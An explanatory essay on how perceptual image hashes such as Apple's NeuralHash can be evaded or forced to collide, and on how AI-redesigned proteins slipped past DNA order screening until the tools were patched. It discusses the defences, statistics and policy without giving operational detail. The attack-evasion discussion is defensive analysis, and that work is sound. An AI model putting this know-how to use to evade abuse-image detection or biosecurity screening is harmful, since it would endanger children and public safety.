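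The paper's experiments show that attackers with white-box access could evade NeuralHash. They are weaker evidence for its other warning, that attackers could frame innocent users, because they tested the hash without Apple's match threshold, second hash or human reviewers.

### Protection against false accusations only

Apple's system would report an account only if it had enough NeuralHash matches, the second hash confirmed them and a reviewer agreed. Each added condition can only shrink the set of accounts that Apple reports. The table shows how this affects the two kinds of attack.

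| Safeguard | Forced collisions | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of about 30 matches | Attacker must get many colliding images into the victim's account | No help, and smaller collections go unreported |
| Second hash on the server | Rejects them if the two hashes fail on different images | No help, because it checks only images that NeuralHash has matched |
| Human review | Rejects pictures that are visibly harmless | No help, because reviewers never see missed images |

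The limit increases the effect of missed matches. Someone with 29 listed images would never come to Apple's attention, even if NeuralHash recognised all of them. If it missed half of all listed images, an account would typically need about 60 listed images before Apple could open any vouchers. With PhotoDNA, one match can lead to a warrant and a search of everything else.

Apple could have reduced misses by running the second hash on every photograph and flagging any that either hash matched. But this would have required access to every photograph, and Apple had promised to learn nothing about pictures that did not match. The server could not correct the device's misses because those pictures were encrypted to protect customers' privacy.

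The second hash is most valuable against forced collisions, and its value depends on how independent it is of the first. Rescorla defined independence as two images with the same NeuralHash being unlikely to share the second hash too. If the second hash were a scrambled version of the first, its values would look unrelated, yet every collision in the first would also be a collision in the second. A truly independent second hash that wrongly matched one image in a million would have about a one in 33,000 chance of matching at least one of 30 forced collisions. Rescorla guessed that Apple's two hashes had a similar structure, and suggested that the company publish figures on how often they fail together.

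Reviewers add a different kind of protection because they judge the picture itself. Apple instructed them to confirm only that a low-resolution copy showed abuse. Their review also guards against errors in the list, since a harmless photograph added by mistake or under government pressure would still look harmless to a reviewer. Apple separately required every entry to come from at least two child safety organisations under different governments. Neither measure could detect an image that the device had missed.

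### What the first collision proved

Rescorla answered the question in his title with "Not much". He argued that anyone familiar with perceptual hashes should have expected collisions and that Apple had countermeasures, though imperfect ones. Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher, told Motherboard that forced collisions would only let people "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until the company filtered them out.

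They were right that the collision was foreseeable. Apple had described a defence against deliberately altered images five days before anyone published one.

It is less certain that the later safeguards would have stopped such attacks. MacRumors pointed out that an attacker would need hashes from NCMEC's list and more than 30 colliding images. Encryption hides the listed hashes, but anyone who already has a listed image can compute its hash. At a success rate of 90%, about 33 photographs would produce 30 collisions. The attacker might not be able to get the victim to keep the pictures and upload them to iCloud. If the attacker managed this, only the second hash and the reviewers would be left to protect the victim. Human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police, as Rescorla expected, but it would work less well if attackers sent huge numbers of images. Apple never launched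 the system, so nobody has tested how many colliding images would have reached reviewers.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, did not accept Apple's point that the final hash would be different. He told Motherboard that if collisions existed for the extracted version, he expected "they'll exist in the system Apple eventually activates". He acknowledged that Apple might change the hash before launch but considered the collision a valid proof of concept.

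Later research supports Green. White-box attacks that Sun and colleagues ran in 2026 nearly always worked against hashes that use neural networks. Rescorla gave a reason to expect this. Because similar images get similar hashes, an attacker can move towards a chosen hash in small steps and check whether each one helps. Rescorla wasn't sure that anyone could design a perceptual hash without that property. But Green's argument applies to the hash, and a system can survive a weak hash if its other checks reject the false matches.

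Schneier (2021) made the broadest criticism, writing in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". This is wrong about false accusations, because Apple had discussed altered images, coerced child safety organisations and malicious reviewers. Schneier has a much better case on evasion. None of Apple's seven security and privacy requirements for the system concerns missed matches, and Apple published its count of false matches but not how many altered copies the hash failed to recognise.

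Rescorla saw this gap too but thought it mattered little, because people could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. He thought the design assumed that nobody would make a real attempt at evasion. That is a reasonable assumption for a system meant to catch careless people, and the number of abuse images that platforms find with PhotoDNA suggests there are many such people. The assumption would not hold if a law required scanning in every messaging app, because users could no longer opt out in the settings and those with something to hide would have a strong reason to alter their images.

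### On-device scanning in UK and EU law

Governments took up the idea mainly because a provider's servers cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages. Scanning on the device, also called client-side scanning, would check an image before it is encrypted. By early December 2026 neither the UK nor the EU required it.

In the UK, Ofcom announced on 16 November that it "does not have powers under the [Online Safety] Act to regulate devices". *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that campaigners had asked for such scanning. The new rules instead require large platforms to look for abuse material in content that users share publicly, including images that nobody has yet fingerprinted. They will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

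The European Commission's original 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted content. The EU has so far relied on temporary rules that let providers scan voluntarily. These rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU restored them until 3 April 2028. The renewed version excludes end-to-end encrypted communications (CADE Project, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*).

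Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. In late November they had provisionally left encrypted content out, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow providers to scan on the device (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). The European Parliament wants detection orders aimed at suspects instead of voluntary scanning of everyone. Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026).

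The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, will stay in force until April 2028.

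## Image matching with a mathematical guarantee

Attack tests can show that a hash is weak but cannot prove it safe, since somebody may later find a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks broke many defences that had looked robust. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can succeed, whatever method the adversary uses. For an image matcher, this means that if an image matches an entry on the reference list, every altered version within the radius will match too.

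Researchers have produced such proofs for perceptual hashes in two ways. CertPHash trains a new hash, while DualShield adds protection to an existing one. Both guarantees cover much smaller changes than an adversary is willing to make, so most of the practical protection still has to be established by measurement.

### CertPHash

In *CertPHash* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the hashes of PhotoDNA and PDQ while limiting how far a small change to an image could move its hash. They also trained the networks to keep the hashes of different images farther apart than the matching threshold.

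The proof tracks ranges of possible values through the network. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that multiplies a number by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and replaces any negative result with zero between steps. If the input lies between −1 and 2, the first step gives −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The next two steps give 0 to 12 and 0 to 48, so no permitted input can produce an output above 48. In a real hash network, the same method gives a range for every number in the hash. If even the most distant hash within those ranges matches the original, no permitted change can cause a miss.

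Yang and colleagues tested 10,000 everyday photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They proved that none could evade the hash if each colour value changed by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. For a network trained on examples of attacks, without the range calculation, the same proof succeeded for only 0.01% of the photographs. They also proved that 95% of images were safe from forced collisions, but only for handwritten digits and a small network, because the method was too slow for larger ones.

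A hash that matches everything is easy to certify against evasion, so the guarantee can hide a serious defect. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how much information each bit of a hash carries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary PDQ scored 1.00 and the CertPHash version scored 0.43 to 0.50, about what a bit would score if it had the same value in nine images out of ten. Two unrelated images would then differ in about 18% of their bits. Sun and colleagues counted any difference up to 20% as a match, which probably explains why the CertPHash version matched every pair of unrelated images in their test.

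### A majority vote over noisy comparisons

DualShield, which Sun and colleagues built, keeps the hash function unchanged but replaces the single comparison with a majority vote over many. For each comparison, the matcher adds fresh random noise to the reference image and to the upload, hashes both, and checks whether the hashes match.

Cohen and colleagues had proved a guarantee for this kind of vote, known as randomized smoothing, when a classifier does the voting. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) pointed out that the method doesn't carry over directly to image retrieval, because the network produces a long list of numbers instead of a label. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by voting on the final decision, "match" or "no match", which is a label.

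Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, and p the probability that a noisy comparison gives a match. The certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. R limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

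The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and a share p of the cloud matches. An adversary who alters the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case for the defender, all the non-matching images lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's change. That boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A change of length δ brings the centre δ/σ standard deviations closer, which leaves a matching share of

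Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).

The majority is lost when this share falls to one half, at δ = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other arrangement of the non-matching images leaves a share at least as large.

Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.10, with colour values from 0 to 1. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so they counted 5,000 votes and took the lowest plausible value of p at 99.9% confidence. If every vote is for a match, that value solves p⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so p is 0.9986, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.993 and R is 0.2993. In the worst case, changes of length 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would reduce the matching share to 97.7%, 84% and about half, respectively. More noise with less agreement can give the same radius. With σ = 0.13 and p = 0.99, R is 0.13 × 2.33, or about 0.30.

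Seven of the eight hashes had an average certified radius of 0.2993, and the eighth had 0.2987. The votes were therefore almost always unanimous, and the number of votes set the radius. The true safe distance may be larger, but proving a radius of 0.4 with the same noise would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. Raising σ also enlarges the radius, as long as the hash can still recognise the noisier images. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.00 in an image classifier, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%.

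The guarantee applies to a vote with unlimited comparisons. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary may be able to bring the vote close to an even split while staying inside the radius, and a real matcher with a limited number of comparisons could then fail to reach a decision.

### What a radius of 0.3 covers

The test images measured 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values. A change of length 0.3, spread evenly over these values, alters each by about 0.09 of a grey level, compared with about 0.2 on a 224 by 224 image. An ordinary image file can store only whole levels, so an edited image with the same dimensions stays within the radius only if it differs from the original in fewer than about 6,000 values, or 0.7% of the total.

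Everyday edits change an image by far more than the certified radius. The mildest random noise in the tests had a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives it a length of about 9, or 30 times the certified radius. Every protected hash still matched all the images with that noise, but this is a test result that the proof does not guarantee.

Known attacks are also outside the radius. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports white-box attacks on several undefended matchers based on neural networks. Changes of at most 2 grey levels per value, which a viewer would not notice, defeated the matchers on every image. At 512 by 512 pixels, such a change can have a length of 7, so the theorem alone cannot rule out even an invisible attack.

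The guarantees from CertPHash and DualShield are hard to rank because they cover different kinds of change. CertPHash's covers changes of up to 8 levels in every value, while DualShield's covers a change of 76 levels in a single value, but only if nearly all the others stay the same.

Neither guarantee covers rotation or cropping. Turning an image 512 pixels wide by one degree moves the pixels near its edges by about four positions, which can change their values a great deal while the picture looks almost the same. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, formally verify neural networks against small rotations, scaling, shearing and shifts. The results can be poor even for simple tasks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested a network that judges whether a runway is visible, and could certify only 1% of the images against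 camera rotations of one degree. The network had no special training for robustness, so one with such training might do better.

### Adjusting images before publication

The second part of DualShield changes the reference image before publication. An optimiser searches for small changes that make altered copies match more reliably and keep unrelated images from matching. The adjusted image is then both published and used as the entry on the reference list, so an adversary has to start from an image that is already harder to disguise.

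Sun and colleagues describe these adjustments as imperceptible, but their measurements show this is true only for some hashes. On a standard index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, adjusted images scored 0.91 to 0.99 for the two CertPHash versions and only 0.61 to 0.76 for the other six hashes. Images scored about 0.62 after the smallest white-box attack on an unprotected hash. For the worst-affected hashes, the defence therefore altered the picture about as much as an attack did. A publisher could choose a weaker adjustment, but it would give less protection.

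### What the tests measured

Sun and colleagues tested the eight hashes on everyday photographs from two collections and on AI-generated images. The table gives averages over all eight hashes. The figures for ordinary edits cover seven kinds of edit, each at its mildest setting.

| | Original hash | Vote only | Vote and adjusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed: certified radius | None for six of the eight | 0.252 | 0.299 |
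| Measured: successful white-box attacks | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Measured: successful black-box attacks | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| Measured: misses after ordinary edits | 0.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |

The attacks had lengths of 40, 90 and 180, which are between 130 and 600 times the certified radius and correspond to average changes of about 11, 26 and 52 grey levels. White-box attacks on the full defence succeeded 0.09% of the time at length 40, 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180. Results also varied a lot between hashes. At length 180, attacks evaded SimDINO 98.3% of the time but HybridHash only 3% of the time.

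Sun and colleagues treat the visible damage from the largest attacks as a drawback for the attacker. That is reasonable for stolen artwork, which loses value when it looks bad. But people who trade abuse images may not mind the damage, so the results for the largest attacks are the relevant ones in their case.

The averages also overstate DualShield's protection because they include the two CertPHash versions. No attack evaded either version with the full defence, but even the more selective one matched 5.7% of unrelated pairs. Against a reference list of 80,000 entries, that rate would produce about 4,500 false matches for every harmless upload. Without these two versions, the average success rate of white-box attacks against the full defence is 15.8%.

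For five of the other hashes, Sun and colleagues found no false matches with the full defence, but they tested only 2,000 pairs per hash. A false-match rate of one in a thousand would often go unnoticed in a sample of that size, yet it would produce 80 false matches per upload against the same list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had to hash between about 25,000 and 131,000 images, depending on the threshold, before PhotoDNA produced a false match, and even 25,000 images form more than 300 million pairs.

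Protection against attacks also made some hashes worse at matching images after ordinary edits. The full defence raised the miss rate on these edits from 0.5% to 23.6% for SSCD, a hash designed to detect copied images, and most of these misses came from cropping and rotation. SimDINO's miss rate rose from 0.1% to 8.9% and NeuralHash's from zero to 7.7%. These misses also weaken security, because an adversary can easily crop a picture. A platform that used DualShield with SSCD would stop most of the sophisticated attacks in the study but miss many more cropped copies.

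### Images already in circulation

Platforms can't adjust known abuse images before publication because the images are already in circulation, and nobody can replace the existing copies. Only the vote is available for these images, and it gives much weaker protection. It reduced the success rate of black-box attacks only from 20.6% to 18.0%, and white-box attacks still succeeded 43.8% of the time. Sun and colleagues appear to have measured the white-box rate on images altered to fool the original hash, so an attack aimed at the vote might succeed more often.

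The guarantee is also weaker with the vote alone. Only 51% of NeuralHash's matching pairs had a certified radius of at least 0.2, compared with all of them when the reference images were adjusted. The vote also caused most of the additional misses after ordinary edits, so a platform using only the vote would accept much of DualShield's drawback without getting most of its benefit.

The vote is also hard to use in practice because it adds noise to the reference image, and platforms that look for abuse material usually hold only its hashes. A child protection organisation that lawfully keeps the images would have to run the comparisons itself or supply the hashes of many noisy copies of each one. The platform would also have to hash every upload many times. Even 100 votes for each of the 9.6 billion items that Microsoft scanned in 2024 would require nearly a trillion hash calculations. CertPHash,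 once trained, needs only one calculation per image. It also works for images already in circulation, but an organisation that holds the originals would have to compute new hashes for the whole list.

DualShield is better suited to photographers and news agencies that want to trace copies of their own work. They control the first published version, can keep the original for comparison, and can decide how much visible change to accept.

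## Screening DNA orders against AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software judges a DNA order by how closely it resembles known dangerous sequences, because the company receiving the order can't tell by looking whether a redesigned version of a harmful protein works. The person who redesigned it can't tell by looking either, whereas someone who alters an abuse image can see whether it is still recognisable.

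In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI design software could rewrite harmful proteins in ways that similarity-based screening of DNA orders often missed. Toolmakers have since patched their screening software, which now recognises most of the rewritten proteins that look likely to work. How much the remaining misses matter depends on how many of those proteins would actually work, and the main laboratory evidence on this comes from proteins designed with early 2024 software.

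### Why laboratories order DNA

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. DNA carries the instructions for making the protein, written in four chemical letters called nucleotides. Three letters specify one amino acid, so a protein of 300 amino acids needs about 900 letters of DNA. A cell that receives this DNA can make the protein.

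Researchers can get a gene by sending its sequence to a company as text and receiving the DNA by post, without extracting it from the organism that carries it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* gives the example of a scientist who wants to study a protein that might help treat a rare neurological disorder. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) based on workshops with DNA companies, toolmakers and US officials.

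A harmful protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually starts with buying the DNA. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls DNA synthesis a "choke point". An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced screening recommendations in 2009, and the US health department followed in 2010. Most screening was still voluntary and uneven in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). The US policy of November 2026 covers only federal grantees, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

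### How software compares an order with known threats

A screening tool lines up the ordered sequence with sequences in a database and scores how closely they match. If two chains of 100 amino acids have the same amino acid at 90 positions, they are 90% identical. Practical scoring methods also allow for missing or extra amino acids, and they penalize a swap between chemically similar amino acids less than a swap between dissimilar ones. The distance d used earlier for similarity matchers grows as the match gets worse.

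Many companies look for an order's best match, the known sequence it most resembles, instead of using a fixed threshold t. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, a company flags an order for inquiry if its best match in the database is a sequence of concern. The 2024 US screening framework similarly defined a sequence of concern as one whose best match comes from a federally regulated pathogen or toxin.

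The best-match rule is useful because dangerous and harmless organisms share many ordinary genes. A gene for digesting sugar might look much the same in a dangerous bacterium and its harmless relatives. Software with a fixed threshold would flag every close copy, while the best-match rule flags only those whose closest match is the dangerous bacterium's version.

The rule is still based on where a sequence comes from, not what it does. EBRC points out that many sequences found only in regulated organisms are benign, while some hazardous ones come from unregulated organisms. Government lists also name organisms and toxins without giving the sequences to look for. The gene synthesis consortium has been compiling those sequences, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to continue the work with outside experts. Participants in EBRC's workshops discussed a single shared database, which would make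 screening more consistent, but they saw no easy answer to who would choose its contents, pay for it and maintain it.

Under the practices that EBRC recommends, a company verifies the identity of every customer, but checks for a legitimate purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern. If the company can't confirm a legitimate purpose, it declines the order. A false match therefore delays a legitimate laboratory and makes some work for the company's staff, which is much milder than a false accusation of possessing abuse images. A miss is more serious, as it would have been in Apple's system, because an order that the software fails to flag skips the check for a legitimate purpose.

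EBRC reported in January 2025 that companies had no way to measure how well their screening worked. NIST, the US standards institute, began monthly tests that August and describes them in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Each test has 1,000 sequences. The software should flag 200 dangerous sequences and pass 200 harmless ones, and NIST doesn't grade the other 600. As of July 2026, the median company flagged 96.75% of the dangerous sequences. Median accuracy on the dangerous and harmless sequences together was 97.88%.

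To pass, a company must flag more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classify more than 75% correctly overall. If NIST calculates accuracy over the 400 graded sequences, a company that missed nothing could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. The test therefore allows far more false matches than misses. That makes sense as long as a false match only leads to a few questions, though a company that flagged half its harmless orders would soon have too few staff to ask them. NIST calls this a test of baseline screening, so a company can't infer from a good score how its software would handle a protein that AI has redesigned.

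### Why similar sequences usually do similar things

When two species descend from a common ancestor, each inherits its proteins, and random mutations then change the two copies of each protein separately. Organisms with mutations that damage an important protein leave fewer offspring, so many of these mutations disappear, and those that remain are mostly ones the protein can tolerate. Two natural proteins with very similar sequences have therefore usually inherited the same shape and function. Biologists call proteins related by ancestry homologs.

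Two proteins can do the same job with very different sequences, because many different chains fold into nearly the same shape. A chain of only 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and evolution has produced a negligible share of them. This mattered little to screening while the only dangerous proteins anyone could order were natural ones or slight modifications of them, because a database could hold the natural versions.

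AI design software can propose a sequence for a chosen shape directly, without the long series of small, tested changes that evolution needs. The result is a synthetic homolog, a protein whose sequence differs from the natural one but whose predicted structure is similar. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Screening that compares sequences will do badly on these proteins, as word matching does on paraphrases.

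Natural mutations and routine laboratory modifications leave most of a sequence unchanged, as compression does with a photograph, so they do little to prepare a screening tool for AI-redesigned proteins. Design software can change much of a sequence at once while preserving whatever the user wants to keep. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology at Newcastle University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that such tools could produce dangerous proteins with "little homology to sequences of concern". He noted that industry screening depends largely on homology.

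### The Paraphrase Project

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began the work while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, used openly available software to generate thousands of versions of one toxin, then asked two large DNA companies to check whether their screening would recognise them. All of this took place on computers. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that most of the redesigned versions might have evaded screening.

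The full study was much larger, covering roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that "not all" of the tools could reliably detect redesigned sequences, which implies that some already could. Popular accounts of sequences passing through screening undetected describe the first experiment, which used one toxin, and make the industry as a whole look less prepared than it was.

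Toolmakers in the project then updated their detection software. The patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that mattered most by the study's measure. Microsoft says the group distributed the patch to DNA companies around the world.

Screening tools recovered most of their lost detection ability within months, which is encouraging compared with the limited success of defences for image hashes. But the two kinds of test are not equivalent, because the attacks on image hashes searched for a failure in the particular hash under test, while the 97% is an average over variants that the project generated in bulk. Such an average can be high even if a determined search would still find failures.

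### What the 97% counts

Wittmann and colleagues calculated the 97% detection rate only for variants that were more likely, by computer measures, to work like the natural protein. Science News reported that screening failed to flag about 3% of variants, which sounds like 3% of all 76,000.

It is reasonable to count only the variants that would work, because missing a redesigned protein that doesn't work does no harm. Patching the tools to catch every useless variant would mean matching on much weaker resemblances, which would flag more innocent orders. However, the figure depends on a computer's predictions of which variants would work.

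An invented example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose a design program produces 1,000 variants, other software judges 200 of them likely to work, and a laboratory could later test them all.

| | Judged likely to work | Judged unlikely to work | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the screening tool | 194 | 500 | 694 |
| Found to work in the laboratory | 40 | 8 | 48 |

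The tool detects 97% of the likely variants and 69% of all variants. A safety official would most like to know what share of the 48 working proteins it flags, which could be anywhere from 71% to 100%. In the worst case, the six misses in the first column and eight of the 300 misses in the second are all working proteins, so the tool flagged only 34 of the 48. Nobody can narrow this range without laboratory results for the variants the tool missed.

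There is some reason to expect the true share to be towards the high end. Redesigned sequences are harder to recognise the more they differ from the natural one, but each additional change could also break the protein, so misses should be more common among variants that don't work. This tendency becomes less reliable as design software improves.

The 97% is also a mean over several tools, so a company needs to know the result for the tool it runs. In another invented example, four tools that detected 99%, 99%, 99% and 91% of variants would have a mean of 97%, but the weakest would miss three times as many variants as a tool that detected 97%.

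### Keeping the method private until the patch was ready

Horvitz and his colleagues treated the discovery like a software "zero-day", a vulnerability that its finder keeps confidential until a fix is available. They consulted Microsoft's security staff and modelled their response on how emergency teams handle serious software flaws. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the partners worked confidentially for 10 months and published only once the patches were widely in use.

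Jacob Beal, who worked on the patches at RTX BBN Technologies, a company that makes screening software, asked early on whom the group could safely tell. He saw no point in withholding the problem from people who already had the skills to find it, but he didn't see a reason to help anyone else find it. This is a good argument for keeping the problem secret temporarily. The design software was openly available, so others could have found the problem too, and a permanent secret would have protected companies only until someone found it.

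Publication then raised the question of how much detail to release. Microsoft describes a consultation with government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some participants wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while some wanted restraint. The group settled on making the paper public and dividing the data and code into several access tiers according to how hazardous they are. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the data and code.

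Researchers who want the restricted material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality before they receive anything. IBBIS may release material once it is no longer risky, and may hand the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this permanently. The journal *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes it is the first leading scientific journal to formally endorse one of this kind.

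PhotoDNA's secrecy long kept outsiders from checking its error rates. Tiered access avoids this problem for screening tools, since qualified outsiders can at least request the data and check the results. How well this works depends largely on whether the committee grants access to researchers who want to show that the patches are weaker than advertised as readily as to those who want to improve them.

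The people who maintain databases of dangerous sequences also disagree about how accessible those databases should be, according to EBRC. It recommends stronger protection for databases that include new threats or sequences from unregulated organisms. A plain list of dangerous sequences contains the hazardous information itself, whereas a platform can distribute hashes of abuse images without distributing the images.

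### Do the redesigned proteins work?

The Paraphrase Project made no proteins, so it could not show how many of the missed variants were dangerous. Krasnogor called this an important limitation, and the paper acknowledges it. He said that turning a computer-generated sequence into a useful amount of a working toxin takes "expertise, equipment, time and money", and that many of the worrying designs may be impractical to make. He still wanted action before further advances made testing and production cheaper.

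Testing harmful proteins would create the danger that screening is meant to prevent, so Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins as stand-ins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Researchers at NIST worked with Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience. They gave the design software basic, moderate and advanced challenges that took into account whether cells would produce the protein, whether it would fold, and whether it would interact correctly with other molecules. They then measured the redesigned proteins' activity in the laboratory.

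Many of the designs failed in practice. Ikonomova and colleagues found that the software could produce proteins with predicted structures similar to the original, "but without necessarily retaining activity". A predicted structure is a forecast of the protein's overall shape, whereas its activity can depend on the exact position of a few atoms and on how the molecule moves. The cell may also make too little of the protein. So a good structural score is evidence that a variant might work, but many variants with good scores don't.

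An adversary needs a protein that still works and a sequence that the screening software doesn't recognise. Ikonomova and colleagues' main conclusion was that current AI design systems could not yet reliably achieve both for a given protein. This supports the idea that the changes needed to escape a match tend to damage the protein.

"Reliably" leaves room for occasional success, and an adversary may need only one. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt with an image takes almost no effort, so even a thousand attempts for one success is manageable. An attempt with a protein includes making it and measuring what it does, and Ikonomova and colleagues concluded that such testing takes significant time, technical skill and resources. A low success rate therefore protects DNA screening far better than it would protect an image matcher.

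Tests on stand-ins show how well the software preserves function in the proteins the team chose, but a harmful protein could be easier or harder to redesign than any of them. Applying the results to harmful proteins therefore relies on analogy, though a responsible laboratory probably could not do much better.

A later abstract of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* no longer refers to "current" systems and limits the conclusion to common design models "in use at the time this study was initiated (early 2024)". The finding still stands for those models, but they are now nearly three years old, so it is weak evidence about the software available at the end of 2026.

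NIST has run much larger tests since then. With Harvard Medical School and the Align Foundation, a non-profit, it measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven design models and found that performance differed between approaches. With Align and the company Profluent Bio, it measured about 40,000 more within just over two months of receiving the sequences. NIST presents these as measurements of activity, and they don't show how many of the active variants a screening tool would miss. They therefore can't confirm or overturn the conclusion about evading screening while staying active.

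They do bear on the cost of checking. In 2025 Ikonomova and colleagues emphasised that such tests were demanding, and a year later a group of specialised laboratories could run tens of thousands at a time. An individual adversary doesn't have those laboratories, and a test designed for one enzyme won't necessarily work for a different kind of protein. Even so, the protection from a high c is likely to weaken. Microsoft expects laboratory automation and AI agents to make it easier for less experienced people to turn a design into a physical product.

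James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, and that it was "incredibly rare" for screening to flag an order for a concerning protein. His first claim can only cover attempts that somebody noticed. If he is roughly right, DNA companies have few real attempts to learn from, whereas platforms that search for abuse images find millions of matches a year. The companies therefore have to rely on exercises like the Paraphrase Project to find out where their tools fail.

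### Recognising short pieces

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, June 2026) reported a harder test of four recently patched tools, which had to recognise short pieces of the redesigned proteins' DNA. Two of the four robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further modification, and the other two improved after upgrades. Recognising pieces that short is more than the US screening framework had called for. NIST built its first test set from pieces of 200 nucleotides and is preparing a new one with pieces of 50, because screening guidelines are becoming stricter.

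Short pieces are harder to screen because they contain less evidence. Fifty nucleotides specify only 16 complete amino acids, while 200 specify 66. Suppose a simple tool flags a piece if at least half its amino acids match a stretch of a listed protein, and unrelated proteins agree at any one position with a probability of 1 in 20. The chance that an unrelated stretch reaches that threshold is less than one in a trillion trillion for 66 amino acids, but about one in 2.9 million for 16. A list with a million amino acids offers about a million places to match, so the tool would flag roughly 30% of all harmless 50-nucleotide pieces.

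Real tools use better scoring than this, and they need to. A tool that recognises short, altered pieces has to accept fairly loose matches based on very little information, which makes false matches much more common. Detecting such pieces robustly is therefore a considerable achievement if the number of false matches stays manageable.

The result also suggests that the patches work beyond the earlier test, since two tools passed a harder test without further changes. It is less informative about how the tools would handle future design software. Horvitz also led the original project, and both studies tested redesigned versions of known proteins of concern.

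Although the tools did well, Horvitz concludes that the findings "emphasize the urgency of developing alternate" approaches. A patch can make a tool flag weaker resemblance, but design software may go on producing proteins that resemble natural ones less and less. At some point, a working redesign will look no more like the original than an unrelated protein does. No threshold on sequence similarity can then separate the redesign from unrelated proteins, though nobody has shown how close that point is.

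### Alternatives to comparing sequences

Several groups want screening tools to assess what a protein does. EBRC discussed replacing the best-match definition with "functions of concern", and eventually with "properties of concern", which would also account for the cell and environment in which a sequence operates. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) discuss function-based screening in *Beyond sequence similarity*. The group includes people from NIST, Microsoft, IBBIS and several makers of the existing tools, so interest in moving past similarity extends beyond critics of current screening.

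A matcher based on function would use a better distance d, one that stays small when a protein's sequence changes but its function doesn't. Neither biology nor image matching has a perfect distance of this kind, and the NIST experiments showed that even a good structural prediction often fails to identify a working protein.

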